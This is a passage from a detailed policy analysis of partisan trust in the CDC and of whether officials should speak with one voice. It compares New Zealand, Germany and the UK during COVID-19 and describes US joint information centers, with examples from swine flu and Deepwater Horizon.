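Republicans may also have disliked the measures and blamed the agency that recommended them. The timing gives this explanation limited support. Every state had dropped its mask order by the spring of 2022, yet only 19 percent of Republicans rated the CDC positively in 2024. Their ratings rose by ten points within a year of Trump's return to office, when no pandemic orders were left to lift. People can resent a measure long after it ends, so the timing doesn't rule the explanation out. Testing it properly would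 require asking the same people about the measures and the CDC over several years.

The timing of the split best fits the explanation that people took cues from party leaders. Trump attacked the CDC's school guidelines in July 2020 and later said that its director, Robert Redfield, was "confused" about vaccines. In 2023, House Republicans accused Redfield's successor, Rochelle Walensky, of misrepresenting how well the vaccines worked. *An Experimental Study on how Messaging from CDC Affects Attitudes* describes such attacks as a staple of Republican politics. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) notes that ratings of most federal agencies also shift when the presidency changes parties. The CDC's ratings in 2021 and 2025 fit that pattern.

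But timing can't separate a leader's words from everything else that happened under that leader. Two studies from 2020 come closer.

### Trump's change of position on masks

On July 1, 2020, after months of declining to wear a mask, Trump said in a television interview that he thought masks were a good idea. Bartholomew Konechni, a sociologist at Sciences Po in Paris, used the interview as a natural experiment. Petrova (2026) describes the results in *Trump's 2020 pivot on face masks changed Republican behavior*.

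Konechni used a national panel that surveyed the same 5,169 people roughly every two weeks and asked whether they had worn a mask in the past seven days to protect themselves. He compared answers given just before the interview with those given in the days just after it. To check that the change was not a coincidence, he confirmed that the two groups had been on similar trends beforehand and ran the same comparison on random dates when nothing had happened.

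After the interview, Republicans were five percentage points more likely to report wearing a mask, while Democrats' answers did not change. The increase closed about 40 percent of the gap between the parties, which implies the gap had been about 12 points. It was largest in states where infections were rising fastest. However, Republicans were no more likely to believe that masks protect people.

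This is good evidence that a party leader can change what his supporters do. It is also evidence against the idea that Republicans avoided masks only because they disliked them, since a fixed dislike would not have softened after one remark about the Lone Ranger. It is weaker evidence about trust, because Konechni measured mask wearing and beliefs about masks, not opinions of the CDC. If a leader's words can change behavior without changing beliefs, his earlier refusals may have discouraged mask wearing without persuading anyone that the CDC was wrong.

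The result has other possible causes. Loyalty to Trump may have led respondents to say they wore masks when they did not. Texas, where cases were surging, ordered people to wear masks in public on July 2, which could account for some of the increase there. The five points also closed less than half of the party gap. In April, when the CDC first recommended masks and Trump said he wouldn't wear one, his supporters reported about as large an increase as everyone else, so his example did not always matter.

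### Trump voters' trust during 2020

In *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* (2024), Aassve, Capezzone and colleagues tested a different explanation, that people lose trust when a government handles a crisis badly. They surveyed 974 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk three times in 2020, in early April, in late April and May, and just before the November election. Respondents rated their trust in the President, the federal government, the CDC, scientists and several other institutions from one to five. They also answered questions about social trust, meaning trust in other people in general.

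Trust in the federal government fell by 0.21 standard deviations between the first and third surveys. Most of the fall was among people who had voted for Trump in 2016. They also lost trust in Trump himself and in nearly all the other institutions, though not in local government. So Republicans had begun to lose trust in national institutions while a Republican was still president, before the partisan switch that obscures any earlier decline in Gallup's figures.

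In the third survey, the researchers added an experiment, randomly assigning respondents to read a negative message, a positive message or nothing. The negative message pointed out that the United States had 4 percent of the world's population but about 20 percent of its COVID-19 cases and deaths, and that its economy had shrunk by a record amount in one quarter. The positive message described falling death rates among confirmed cases and ten million people returning to work.

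| Change compared with no message, in standard deviations | Trump supporters | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the federal government, after the negative message | −0.29 | −0.01 |
| Trust in the federal government, after the positive message | −0.14 | +0.05 |
| Social trust, after the negative message | +0.04 | −0.10 |

Each figure for Trump supporters is the effect on other respondents plus the estimated difference between the two groups. The negative message lowered Trump supporters' trust in the federal government and hardly affected other respondents' trust. Aassve and colleagues interpret this as disappointment. They argue that voters judge the leaders they chose more harshly than other leaders, and that those who feel let down by institutions look to other people for support.

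The first half of that account has more support than the second. Social trust barely rose among Trump supporters after the negative message, and the rise looks larger because social trust fell among everyone else. The positive message also seems to have lowered Trump supporters' trust, but that result was not statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out that any reminder of the pandemic lowered their trust. The participants were Mechanical Turk users, who are not representative of Americans, and only 504 people answered all three surveys.

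The study still fits poorly with a simple version of the cue explanation, because Trump praised his government's response throughout 2020 and his own voters lost trust in it. Perhaps a leader can turn supporters against an agency more easily than he can keep their trust in a government whose record disappoints them. The study measured trust before Biden took office, so it can't separate the effects of disappointment and the change of president on the much larger fall by 2021.

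### The health department since 2025

The Senate confirmed Kennedy as health secretary in February 2025. In August the administration fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, and the agency's chief medical officer, Debra Houry, resigned. The FDA's head of vaccines, Vinay Prasad, left in March 2026, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. Erica Schwartz became CDC director in August 2026.

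The CDC also rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. In changes that began in October 2025, it cut the number of diseases covered by its routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. It left parents and doctors to decide together on flu and COVID-19 vaccines, and made the hepatitis B vaccine routine only for certain high-risk groups.

Other bodies stopped following the CDC's vaccine advice. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 6 to 23 months, after the CDC had dropped its recommendation for healthy children. In September, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii issued their own advice on winter vaccines as the West Coast Health Alliance. Several northeastern states formed a similar group. Parents could now get conflicting advice about the same vaccine from their pediatrician, their state and the CDC, much as travelers and shoppers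 had about masks in 2020.

Kennedy predicted that the shorter childhood vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". In KFF's January 2026 poll, half of adults had heard about the change. Of those, 53 percent said it made them trust federal health agencies less, 14 percent said more, and the rest said it made no difference. In the same group, 80 percent of Democrats trusted the agencies less, while about half of Republicans said the change had no effect. Republicans' trust in the CDC's vaccine information, which had reached 51 percent in April 2025, was back down to 43 percent.

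People's reports of why their trust changed are not very reliable, since someone who already disliked Kennedy would probably say that any decision he made lowered their trust. But broader survey figures are consistent with those reports. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026) found that the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC's recommendations fell from 92 to 34 percent between spring 2025 and spring 2026, while the share of Republicans who did rose from 63 to 67 percent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that the share of all adults who were "very confident" in the CDC fell from 29 percent in September 2024 to 13 percent in August 2026.

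Makary, when he was commissioner, suggested that trust in doctors and hospitals had also fallen, which would make the agencies' loss of trust part of a general decline. The study he cited covered April 2020 to January 2024, and most of the decline it found happened during the pandemic. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people with confidence in their own doctor or nurse was 88 percent in 2024 and 87 percent in 2026.

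The partisan split in trust extends beyond the CDC. An Associated Press poll, described in KSL's *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns*, found that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in government information had grown much wider on many subjects since Trump's first term. So some of the Democrats' loss of trust in the CDC is probably a reaction to the administration as a whole.

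### Whether one voice still helps

After the pandemic, many critics wanted federal health officials to speak with one voice. A single message works best if people in both parties trust the officials delivering it, but in Gallup's polls, those officials don't have the trust of a majority in either party.

The odds calculation used for masks shows how partisan trust changes the effect of a message. Suppose, for illustration, that Republicans and Democrats both start out 50 percent confident that a precaution works. Republicans think the CDC is right 80 percent of the time and a doctors' association is right 60 percent of the time. Democrats think the CDC is right 50 percent of the time and the doctors' association is right 80 percent of the time.

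| What people hear | Republicans' confidence | Democrats' confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CDC alone says the precaution works | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| The CDC and the doctors independently say it works | 86% | 80% | 6 points |
| The CDC says it works and the doctors say it doesn't | 73% | 20% | 53 points |

If only the CDC speaks, it creates a partisan gap. If the doctors' association independently reaches the same conclusion, most of the gap disappears. If the two contradict each other, the gap is larger than if the doctors had said nothing. When trust depends on party, it therefore matters more that several bodies give the same advice, and it is less useful to have one of them speak for all.

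If the American Medical Association and the CDC disagreed on a vaccine's safety, 34 percent of adults said they would follow the association's advice and 15 percent the CDC's, according to CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA* (2026). About half chose neither. SSRS's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports that in a November 2025 survey, more people in every party would accept the association's advice than the CDC's. Adults aged 65 and over preferred the association by 50 to 13 percent, while those under 30 slightly preferred the CDC. These answers are about a hypothetical disagreement, and the survey didn't track what people did.

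State and local health departments may not be a complete substitute for the CDC. In Harvard's 2026 poll, 66 percent of adults trusted their state agency's recommendations and 70 percent their local one's, compared with 50 percent for the CDC. But in a year, trust had fallen 14 points for state agencies and 12 for local ones, which suggests that some of the distrust of the CDC had spread to them.

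Independent bodies can also agree only when the evidence supports the same advice. When the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, pediatricians could either endorse a claim that large studies contradict or disagree with the agency in public. A rule that everyone must speak with one voice would have required them to stay silent. The calculation counts every widening of the gap as a harm, but if the doctors are right, the CDC has misled Republicans, who are still 73 percent confident in its claim.

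Any arrangement that relies on the party that currently favors the CDC will also last only until the next election. Brian Castrucci, head of the de Beaumont Foundation, which ran the poll with Harvard, told reporters that Republicans' trust could drop again under another Democratic president, according to PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*. Some public bodies have similar support from both parties. In Pew's 2026 survey, 70 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats had a favorable view of the National Weather Service, a federal agency that regularly warns people to take shelter or leave their homes. Its forecasts are easier to check than the CDC's advice, because people find out within days whether the storm came, and following its warnings rarely disrupts people's lives for more than a few days.

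## One national message or several: New Zealand, Germany and the UK

New Zealand came closest to giving its people a single official message during the pandemic. The Prime Minister and the most senior health official announced much of the advice together, and the national government made the rules. Germany's 16 states could each make their own rules, so their leaders tried to agree on common ones in long meetings with the Chancellor. The UK began with one slogan for its four nations and kept it for seven weeks.

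### New Zealand's alert levels and daily briefings

On March 21, 2020, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a scale of four alert levels and placed New Zealand at level 2. Officials published the rules for all four levels at once, so people could read what a full lockdown would involve before one began four days later.

| Level | Official label | What it meant in 2020 | First used nationwide |
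|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare | Border controls, few limits on daily life | June 8 |
| 2 | Reduce | Shops, schools and restaurants open with distancing; limits on gatherings | March 21 |
| 3 | Restrict | Stay home except for essentials and some work or school; businesses trade without customers on the premises | March 23 |
| 4 | Lockdown | Stay home; only essential businesses open | March 25 |

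In the spring of 2020, a New Zealander could tell whether a shop could open from one number, the alert level, while an American might have had to combine a federal phase, a state order and a county rule. New Zealand's Cabinet chose the level, at first for the whole country and later sometimes for a single region. It described the kind of outbreak that called for each level but set no case count for moving between them, so people knew what a change would mean for them but couldn't predict when it would come.

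Even this system did not always separate advice from law. For the first nine days of the lockdown, ministers and officials told people they had to stay home, but the order then in force only closed premises and banned gatherings. In August 2020 the High Court ruled in *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* that the instruction had been justified but had no legal basis until a new order on April 3.

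Ardern or another minister usually gave the 1 p.m. briefing alongside Ashley Bloomfield, the civil servant who ran the health ministry as Director-General of Health. The format resembled the White House briefings of that spring, but Ardern didn't announce advice and then decline to follow it. A Royal Commission, an independent government-appointed inquiry, later found that the public praised the briefings more than any other part of official communication, according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 Royal Commission releases first report* (2024). Some people who wrote to the inquiry came to feel that Ardern's presence had politicized a health issue.

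The government's critics also had a platform. During the first lockdown, opposition leader Simon Bridges chaired a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials in public by video.

### The "single source of truth"

Early in the pandemic, Ardern told New Zealanders that the government would be their "single source of truth" about the virus. The commissioners accepted that she was trying to counter false information, but the NZ Herald reported that people who wrote to the inquiry frequently cited the phrase as a reason for their mistrust. Chris Hipkins, who became COVID-19 response minister, said Ardern had been talking about a specific issue and never meant that government decisions were beyond dispute. Helen Petousis-Harris, a vaccine researcher at the University of Auckland, said the phrase was a mistake from the beginning.

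Ardern's claim was risky even while the government's information was good. Independent experts who agreed with the government gave people another reason to believe it, and she was in effect telling people they didn't need to listen to those experts. She also made it easier for opponents to treat any later error as proof that the government couldn't be trusted about anything.

The harder test came in August 2021, when the Delta variant reached Auckland. Until then the government had pursued elimination, which meant stamping out every outbreak. Most of the country left lockdown after three weeks, but Auckland's restrictions lasted for months, and the outbreak did not end. On October 4 Ardern hinted at a new approach without naming the strategy that would replace elimination. The commissioners heard that decision-makers had been reluctant to announce the end of elimination because they expected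 a public backlash. The commissioners themselves found it difficult to establish when the strategy had ended.

The government confused people that October by changing course without saying so, even though no other official body was contradicting it. *Government releases first Royal Commission Covid-19 report* (Te Ao Māori News, 2024) gives the commissioners' summary that communications were "highly effective" at first and became "more challenging" over time. They thought more contact with local communities would have helped.

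### How New Zealand's government lost trust

In February 2022 protesters occupied the grounds of Parliament for more than three weeks, and the occupation ended in a riot. The commissioners considered it the most significant civil unrest in New Zealand for some time, and blamed much of the tension on vaccine requirements. They thought requiring vaccination for health and border workers had been reasonable in 2021, but that some requirements covered too many people and stayed in place too long after Omicron had made vaccines much less effective at stopping spread. They found that this had reduced trust in government and contributed to lower uptake of other vaccines. Hipkins said the government had "lost the room" in the last months of the Auckland lockdown.

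People who lost their jobs because of a vaccine requirement had reason to resent the government however well it communicated. More than 80 percent of New Zealanders had two doses by the end of 2021, some of them because of such requirements, while a minority became hostile.

About 13,000 people made submissions to the first phase of the inquiry, according to 1News (2024), and more than 31,000 to the second. People with strong feelings are more likely to write to an inquiry, so the submissions show why some New Zealanders lost trust but can't be used to estimate how many did.

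The second phase covered February 2021 to October 2022. Its three new commissioners concluded in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2026) that the country had responded well overall, but that the government had not adapted its measures early enough to later variants. They added that some people "lost all faith in government and other institutions" and remain hostile to them.

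The second report also started an argument about the briefings. RNZ (2026) reported that a critic accused Hipkins of telling the public every day that he was following health officials' advice when in some cases he wasn't. The dispute was over a two-dose vaccine mandate that stayed in place for a group of people even though advisers had warned against it because of the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Ministers are entitled to reject advice and may have had good reasons, but the public couldn't judge those reasons while it believed that ministers and advisers agreed. Similarly, Americans in August 2020 couldn't see that the CDC's testing guidance was a compromise.

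In July 2026 the government promised to publish, within five working days, the advice behind any major decision that affects people's rights in a future pandemic, according to 1News' *Govt accepts most Covid inquiry recommendations* (2026). It also released all the advice of its vaccine advisory group, according to the National Party's *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry* (2026). National leads the government that replaced Hipkins's Labour government in 2023, so it had a political interest in releasing records of Labour's decisions. 1News noted that both sides of Parliament had at times called the inquiry politicized. The five-day rule will apply to whichever party is in power, though, and it would let ministers keep a single message without hiding the experts' doubts.

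### Germany's meetings of the Chancellor and the states

Germany's nearest equivalent to the CDC is the Robert Koch Institute, which belongs to the federal health ministry. During the pandemic it published case figures, rated the risk to the population and recommended measures, but it couldn't order businesses to close. Under the Infection Protection Act, the states issued most of the orders and local health offices enforced them. As in the United States, the national experts had only an advisory role.

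Germany differed in that Chancellor Angela Merkel and the 16 state premiers met every few weeks, usually by video, to negotiate a common set of rules. Merkel then presented the result at a press conference, typically beside two premiers from other parties. The agreements had no legal force until each state turned them into its own regulations. Premiers who disagreed could attach a written dissent, and some issued looser or stricter rules in their own states.

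These meetings gave Germans an official national position and let them see who disagreed with it. They also made delay more likely, because Merkel needed the premiers' consent. In mid-October 2020, as cases climbed, she wanted tougher restrictions than the premiers would accept. Two weeks later they agreed to close restaurants, bars and theaters across the country.

### The Easter shutdown of 2021

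This arrangement failed worst during the third wave of infections. Merkel and the premiers met from Monday, March 22, 2021, into the early hours of Tuesday. They agreed to ask people to stay home for five days over Easter and to declare Thursday, April 1, and Saturday, April 3, extra "rest days", according to the Oman Observer's *After backlash, Merkel ditches stricter Easter lockdown* (2021). Together with the public holidays, the two days would have created an almost complete shutdown. All shops, including food shops, were to close on the Thursday.

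Germany has detailed laws on public holidays, but the leaders had invented a new category, the "rest day", without defining it. PTA in Love, a website for pharmacy staff, reported at the time in *Doch keine Osteruhetage* that pharmacies didn't know whether they could open. Business groups objected to the closures, and medical experts also criticized the plan.

On Wednesday morning Merkel called the premiers to another meeting and dropped the plan before the legal orders existed. She said it was well meant but "not implementable well enough in the short time available" (Carter, *Germany scraps Easter shutdown plan after widespread criticism*). She called the plan her mistake and took ultimate responsibility, although all 16 premiers had agreed to it.

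The Easter plan is a warning about joint statements. Seventeen leaders approved it, but they were tired, had little time and apparently hadn't asked the people who would have to apply it, so their agreement was weak evidence that it would work. Merkel handled the withdrawal much better. She withdrew the plan within about a day, gave a reason and made clear who was responsible. Nobody took responsibility as clearly for the CDC's August 2020 testing guidance.

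It is hard to tell how much the reversal damaged trust, because Germans had other reasons to lose confidence that month. Cases were rising, vaccination was slow, and the government had suspended and then resumed the AstraZeneca vaccine the week before.

A month later parliament took some of the decisions away from the meetings. Under a federal law that took effect in late April, tighter rules, including night curfews, applied automatically in any district that recorded more than 100 weekly cases per 100,000 people for three days in a row. The law expired at the end of June. Like the CDC's indoor mask advice that July, the law tied its rules to a published number.

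Germany also tried giving the experts more power. In January 2022 the federal government let the Robert Koch Institute define on its website how long a past infection counted as proof of immunity. The institute cut the period overnight from six months to about three. People who had planned to use that proof to enter a restaurant found it had expired. State premiers complained that they had received no warning, and within weeks the politicians took back the power to set the period. The institute may have been right about immunity, but its website update changed the law without anyone preparing the public.

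### From "Stay home" to "Stay alert"

Health is devolved in the UK, so the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each make their own health rules, and the UK government makes England's. In March 2020 all four governments adopted a lockdown and the same slogan, "Stay home, protect the NHS [National Health Service], save lives".

In a televised address to the whole UK on May 10, Prime Minister Boris Johnson replaced "Stay home" with "Stay alert". He encouraged people who couldn't work from home to go back to work and announced a plan to reopen in stages. These changes applied only in England, but he did little to make that clear. The leaders of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept "Stay home". Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, said she didn't know what "Stay alert" meant and asked the UK government not to run the new advertisements in Scotland.

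Unlike "stay home", "stay alert" is not an instruction that people can follow and check, because nobody can see a virus. People in England had to find out from longer documents what they were now allowed to do. Johnson also introduced a COVID-19 alert scale from one to five that day. It looked like New Zealand's, but its levels did not come with fixed rules. England reopened its shops on June 15 while the country was still at level 4, and officials lowered the level to 3 four days later.

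The split confused people who lived near a border or watched the national news. The conflict was unusual, though, because the governments were advising different populations, and each had the legal power to set the rules for its own. A resident of Glasgow might hear the Prime Minister suggest going back to work and Scotland's first minister tell them to stay home. They needed to know that health was devolved to tell which advice applied to them.

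### The Cummings affair

On May 22 two newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's senior aide, had broken the lockdown rules by driving 420 km to a family estate with his child and his wife, who was thought to have COVID-19. Other officials who broke the rules had apologized and resigned at once. Cummings did neither, and the government defended him.

Researchers at University College London were already surveying people about the pandemic. *The Cummings effect*, a letter by Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020) in the medical journal The Lancet, analyzed 220,755 responses from 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between April 24 and June 11. Participants rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). People in England rated the UK government, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their own governments.

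Confidence in the government started to fall in England on May 22 and dropped most steeply around May 25, when Cummings defended himself on television. It fell about 0.4 points between May 21 and 25, according to The Sunday Post's *Public trust in government fell after Cummings Durham trip*. Ratings of health authorities fell by a similar amount when Gretton and colleagues reminded people that advice had changed, though the questions were different.

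The researchers made two comparisons to check whether the affair had caused the drop. They found no similar fall in Scotland or Wales, so people were not losing confidence in every government. English participants' confidence in the health service and in their access to food and medicine didn't fall either, so they hadn't become more pessimistic in general. By mid-June, confidence in the UK government had not recovered.

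This is good evidence that confidence fell, but the comparison with Scotland and Wales is limited. People there rated their own leaders, who had not employed Cummings, so the study can't show whether they also lost confidence in Johnson. Participants were volunteers, though the researchers weighted the sample to match the population. One expert told the Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' comments for journalists, that trust had already been lower in England and that the affair may have been a "last straw".

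The evidence on behavior is weaker. The Sunday Post reported that Cummings had made people less willing to follow the rules. Self-reported compliance was already declining before May 22, and the gap between England and the other two nations grew over the next three weeks. But England was loosening its rules during those weeks, which may have made people there more relaxed about all of them.

Everyone agreed on the rule Cummings had broken, so the affair was also not a case of conflicting advice. A brief passage in *The Cummings effect* about the two weeks before the scandal is more relevant to the "Stay alert" split. Confidence fell in England after Johnson's May 10 address, then stabilized and rose slightly. It didn't clearly fall in Scotland or Wales, whose leaders had called the easing risky and kept their message. So disagreeing with London in public did those governments no measurable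 harm. The survey can't show whether confidence fell in England because people disliked the new slogan or because they thought it was too early to reopen.

Confidence in the government was still markedly lower in England later that year. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Significant rise of ‘no confidence’ in government’s handling of COVID-19*, study lead Daisy Fancourt suggested that people blamed the government for mismanagement and high case numbers as well as for scandals.

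### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found

In November 2025, the UK's official inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its report on political decision-making. She concluded that the four governments' response was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reported that the failure to act sooner could have cost more than 20,000 lives.

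Hallett criticized the devolved governments for relying too much on London to lead the response, so the unity of early 2020 was worth less than it looked. The three devolved governments were largely waiting for the UK government, and when it underestimated the threat, they did too. A joint statement has the same weakness when one body writes it and another signs without checking.

She did not conclude that the four nations must always have the same rules. Her recommendations included better communication between the governments, so that they could align their policies where that made sense and explain any remaining differences. The UK government has broadly agreed with her recommendations.

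### Did having one voice make the difference?

New Zealand had the most unified message of the three countries and the fewest deaths per person. The table shows how the countries differed. The death rates are rough because countries counted deaths in different ways.

| | New Zealand | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main speakers | Prime Minister and Director-General of Health | Chancellor, state premiers and the Robert Koch Institute | Prime Minister and scientific advisers; leaders of the devolved governments |
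| Who issued most orders | National government | 16 states | Four governments, each for its own nation |
| How disagreement became public | Parliament's committee; official advice released later | Written dissents and different state rules | Rival slogans and press conferences |
| COVID-19 deaths | About 1 person in 900 | About 1 in 460 | About 1 in 290 |

Germany had more official voices than the UK but did considerably better, which is evidence against the idea that having fewer voices saved lives. New Zealand's advantage also has simpler explanations. It is a remote island country that closed its border early, and it had about 100 confirmed cases when Ardern announced the lockdown on March 23, 2020. The UK announced its lockdown the same day with more than 6,000 confirmed cases and 335 deaths.

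Like New Zealand, Australia is remote and closed its border early, but its states set their own rules. It also had few deaths in the first two years, so geography and early action probably explain more of New Zealand's low death toll than its single message does.

When Australia's prime minister failed to get state leaders to agree on a reopening plan, the states went their own ways. This added to the public's sense that leaders lacked consensus and led people to question the evidence, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report*. New Zealand avoided that problem but lost trust over mandates and a long lockdown. The Royal Commission noted that New South Wales and Victoria had ended their lockdowns at lower vaccination rates than Auckland, with no associated rise in cases. The Australian states' different policies gave New Zealand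 useful evidence that it couldn't have produced with a single national policy.

Trust is harder to compare because the best survey evidence covers only three of the UK's nations, and its participants rated different governments. New Zealand's later decline in trust was also partly to be expected. Boehm (2023) explains in *Public trust in the government* that trust in government often rises at the start of a crisis and falls as the consequences become clearer. Trust can rise under very different arrangements. Sweden relied much more on recommendations than New Zealand did, and a study that Aassve and colleagues cite found that trust in institutions rose there even among people politically distant from the governing parties.

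Countries also started with different levels of trust. New Zealand's commissioners credited the success of the early lockdowns partly to high trust, social cohesion and clear communication. People who already trust their government will probably accept a single message more readily, so a country with less trust might get worse results from New Zealand's system.

Party competition may matter more than the number of speakers. Germany's main parties all governed somewhere, so supporters of most of them could see one of their own leaders agreeing to the rules. In the UK, the Conservatives governed in London, the Scottish National Party in Edinburgh and Labour in Cardiff. The Scottish and Welsh leaders faced elections in May 2021 and could gain from looking more careful than Johnson. Their supporters may have stayed confident in them because they liked the party, the nation's independence from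 London or the cautious policy. *The Cummings effect* can't separate these reasons, but it shows that not every government involved in a public split lost its people's confidence.

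## Joint information centers: how US emergency managers coordinate public statements

The United States entered the pandemic with a written system for preventing conflicting official statements. It is part of the National Incident Management System, the common rules that fire, police, health and emergency agencies follow when they respond to a disaster together. The rules grew out of a scheme that California firefighters began in the 1970s, according to *An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA published the first national version in 2004. Federal law requires agencies such as the Interior Department to follow the rules, according to the department's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* (2026).

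### Who approves a statement

An incident commander, often a local fire or police chief, runs the response to an emergency. When several agencies share the legal responsibility, their representatives form a unified command and make decisions together. The commander's public information officer collects facts, answers reporters and drafts statements. If several agencies send public information officers, the commander picks one to lead them.

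The officers' contacts, agreements and procedures make up the joint information system, which agencies should set up before an emergency. A joint information center is where the officers work together during an emergency, in one building or online. FEMA's *National Incident Management System Basic Guidance for Public Information Officers* (2020) also provides for a national center, with staff from many federal departments, for emergencies that will last weeks or months or affect a large area.

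FEMA wants the officers to speak "with one voice", but their agencies remain independent. FEMA's motto for this arrangement is "Many voices, one message." Each agency still controls information about its own programs and policies and can publish it, though it should coordinate with the center.

### One message from start to finish

Suppose a freight train derails and a tank car leaks solvent near the river that supplies a town's water. The fire chief is the incident commander, and the town, the water company, the state environmental agency and the railroad all send public information officers. Residents want to know whether they can drink the water.

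The officers gather information from crews at the site, the emergency operations center, reporters' questions and social media. They then verify it, for example by asking the water company's laboratory whether it has tested the river since the crash. The laboratory has done so and expects results at noon the next day. The officers draft a message in plain language that tells people what to do, in this case to drink bottled water until the results arrive.

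Each agency now checks the draft. CDC's *CERC* (2014), part of its manual on crisis and emergency risk communication, recommends that the communication director, the policy director and a subject expert do this. Ideally they read the draft together in one room, without phones. Lawyers review it only if it raises a legal question. Partner agencies get a courtesy copy, but their comments shouldn't delay the release. The fire chief and the lead information officer then approve the message.

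The center releases the message through the press, websites, phone alerts and social media, with translations and sign language. Officers keep watching for rumors. If someone posts that the solvent has reached the next town's reservoir, officers check whether the claim is plausible, where it came from and how much it could affect the response, and correct it if it is false. They also use residents' new questions to shape the next message.

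### When the agencies disagree

Suppose the tests find a small amount of solvent. The water company considers the water safe, but the state agency wants people to avoid it for two more days. The information officers can't settle this, because the disagreement is about the risk, not the wording. They have to take it to the incident commander or unified command, or to a policy group of senior and elected officials. Under FEMA's rules, no statement should go out until the people in charge approve it.

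This works well if someone has the authority to decide for everyone. But the members of a unified command have to agree with each other, and an agency that loses the argument still controls information about its own policies. The CDC advises agencies to write down in advance who may release what, but warns that agreements made "in the sunshine of business-as-usual" may not survive a crisis. If the two sides can't agree in time, they could publish one statement that gives the test result, each side's interpretation of it and the precaution that residents can take in the meantime.

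### First, right and credible

The CDC's *CERC* manual (2018), subtitled "Be First. Be Right. Be Credible.", says that people often come to prefer the first source they hear, that accuracy establishes credibility, and that officials should not compromise on honesty. Its other three principles are to express empathy, promote action and show respect.

The CDC acknowledged in 2014 that being first and being right often conflict. After Mount St. Helens erupted, government scientists wanted several weeks for a panel to review the dangers of the ash, but residents needed answers at once. The CDC's solution is for officials to release what they know, admit what they don't, and tell people when to expect more. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, CDC Director Julie Gerberding decided that credibility mattered most, and the agency admitted what it did not know.

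The principles can also conflict with the goal of one voice. The CDC lists "mixed messages from multiple experts" and late information among its pitfalls, but an agency that avoids mixed messages by waiting for every expert to agree may release information late. If the experts don't agree, officials may be tempted to sound more certain than the evidence allows, as Surgeon General Jerome Adams did about masks in February 2020. The CDC's *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication* advises officials to acknowledge uncertainty and not to over-reassure people.

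### Swine flu in 2009

In April 2009, a new flu virus, H1N1, began spreading in the United States. Richard Besser, the CDC's acting director, later named the "Be First, Be Right, Be Credible" pamphlet as his guide, according to slides by Reynolds (2015). He warned early on that the CDC's advice would probably change as it learned more. On May 1, the agency advised schools with infected students to close for two weeks. On May 5, it withdrew that advice because the illness seemed milder than it had feared and the virus had already spread widely.

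The White House also quickly corrected a contradiction of its own. On April 30, 2009, Vice President Joe Biden said on television that he would tell his family to avoid planes and subways, which went further than the official advice. The White House repeated that advice the same day and apologized for any alarm. President Trump, by contrast, undercut the CDC's mask advice as he announced it in April 2020.

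The swine flu response is a good example of officials following the principles, but it is weak evidence that the principles work. Reynolds was a CDC adviser on risk communication, and the virus was much less deadly than COVID-19. Officials also lost credibility in the fall, when far less vaccine arrived than they had forecast. It is hard to tell how much a joint information center contributed, because the Biden correction depended on the White House wanting to support the official advice.

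Joint information centers have had few independent evaluations. Much of the praise for them and for similar arrangements comes from the agencies involved. For example, the CDC credits an emergency operations center in Palm Beach, Florida, with keeping the response to the 2001 anthrax case there unified.

### Deepwater Horizon: one official number

The most detailed study of a failure is about the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed from the well until mid-July. The Coast Guard led the response through a unified command that included BP, the company responsible for the well. A joint information center issued the official press releases.

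*The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft staff paper from the presidential National Oil Spill Commission, traces the official estimates of the oil flow. On April 24, Coast Guard and BP officials put it at up to 1,000 barrels a day, a figure that appears to have come from BP without supporting documents.

Two days later, a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) sent the response team an unsolicited one-page note to warn that the flow was several times higher. He had judged the speed of the oil by eye and used this calculation:

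oil flow = area of the pipe's opening × speed of the flow × share of the flow that is oil

He assumed an opening 40 centimeters across, a speed of 15 centimeters per second and a flow that was half oil, which gives about 5,000 barrels a day. But he thought the speed could be anywhere from 7 to 30 centimeters per second, which gives about 2,400 to 10,000 barrels a day. He also left out a second leak and called his figures very rough.

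On April 28, Rear Admiral Mary Landry, who was leading the response, told the press that the flow "could be as much as 5,000 barrels". This presented the scientist's middle estimate as a maximum, and it remained the official estimate for a month.

| Date (2010) | Source | Estimate, barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|---|
| April 24 | Coast Guard and BP | Up to 1,000 |
| April 27 | John Amos, SkyTruth | 5,000 to 20,000 |
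| April 28 | Coast Guard, citing NOAA | Up to 5,000 |
| May 1 | Ian MacDonald, Florida State University | 26,500 |
| May 13 | Three university scientists, using BP's video | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| May 27 | Government's Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000 to 19,000, possibly 25,000 |
| June 10 | Flow Rate Technical Group | 20,000 to 40,000 |
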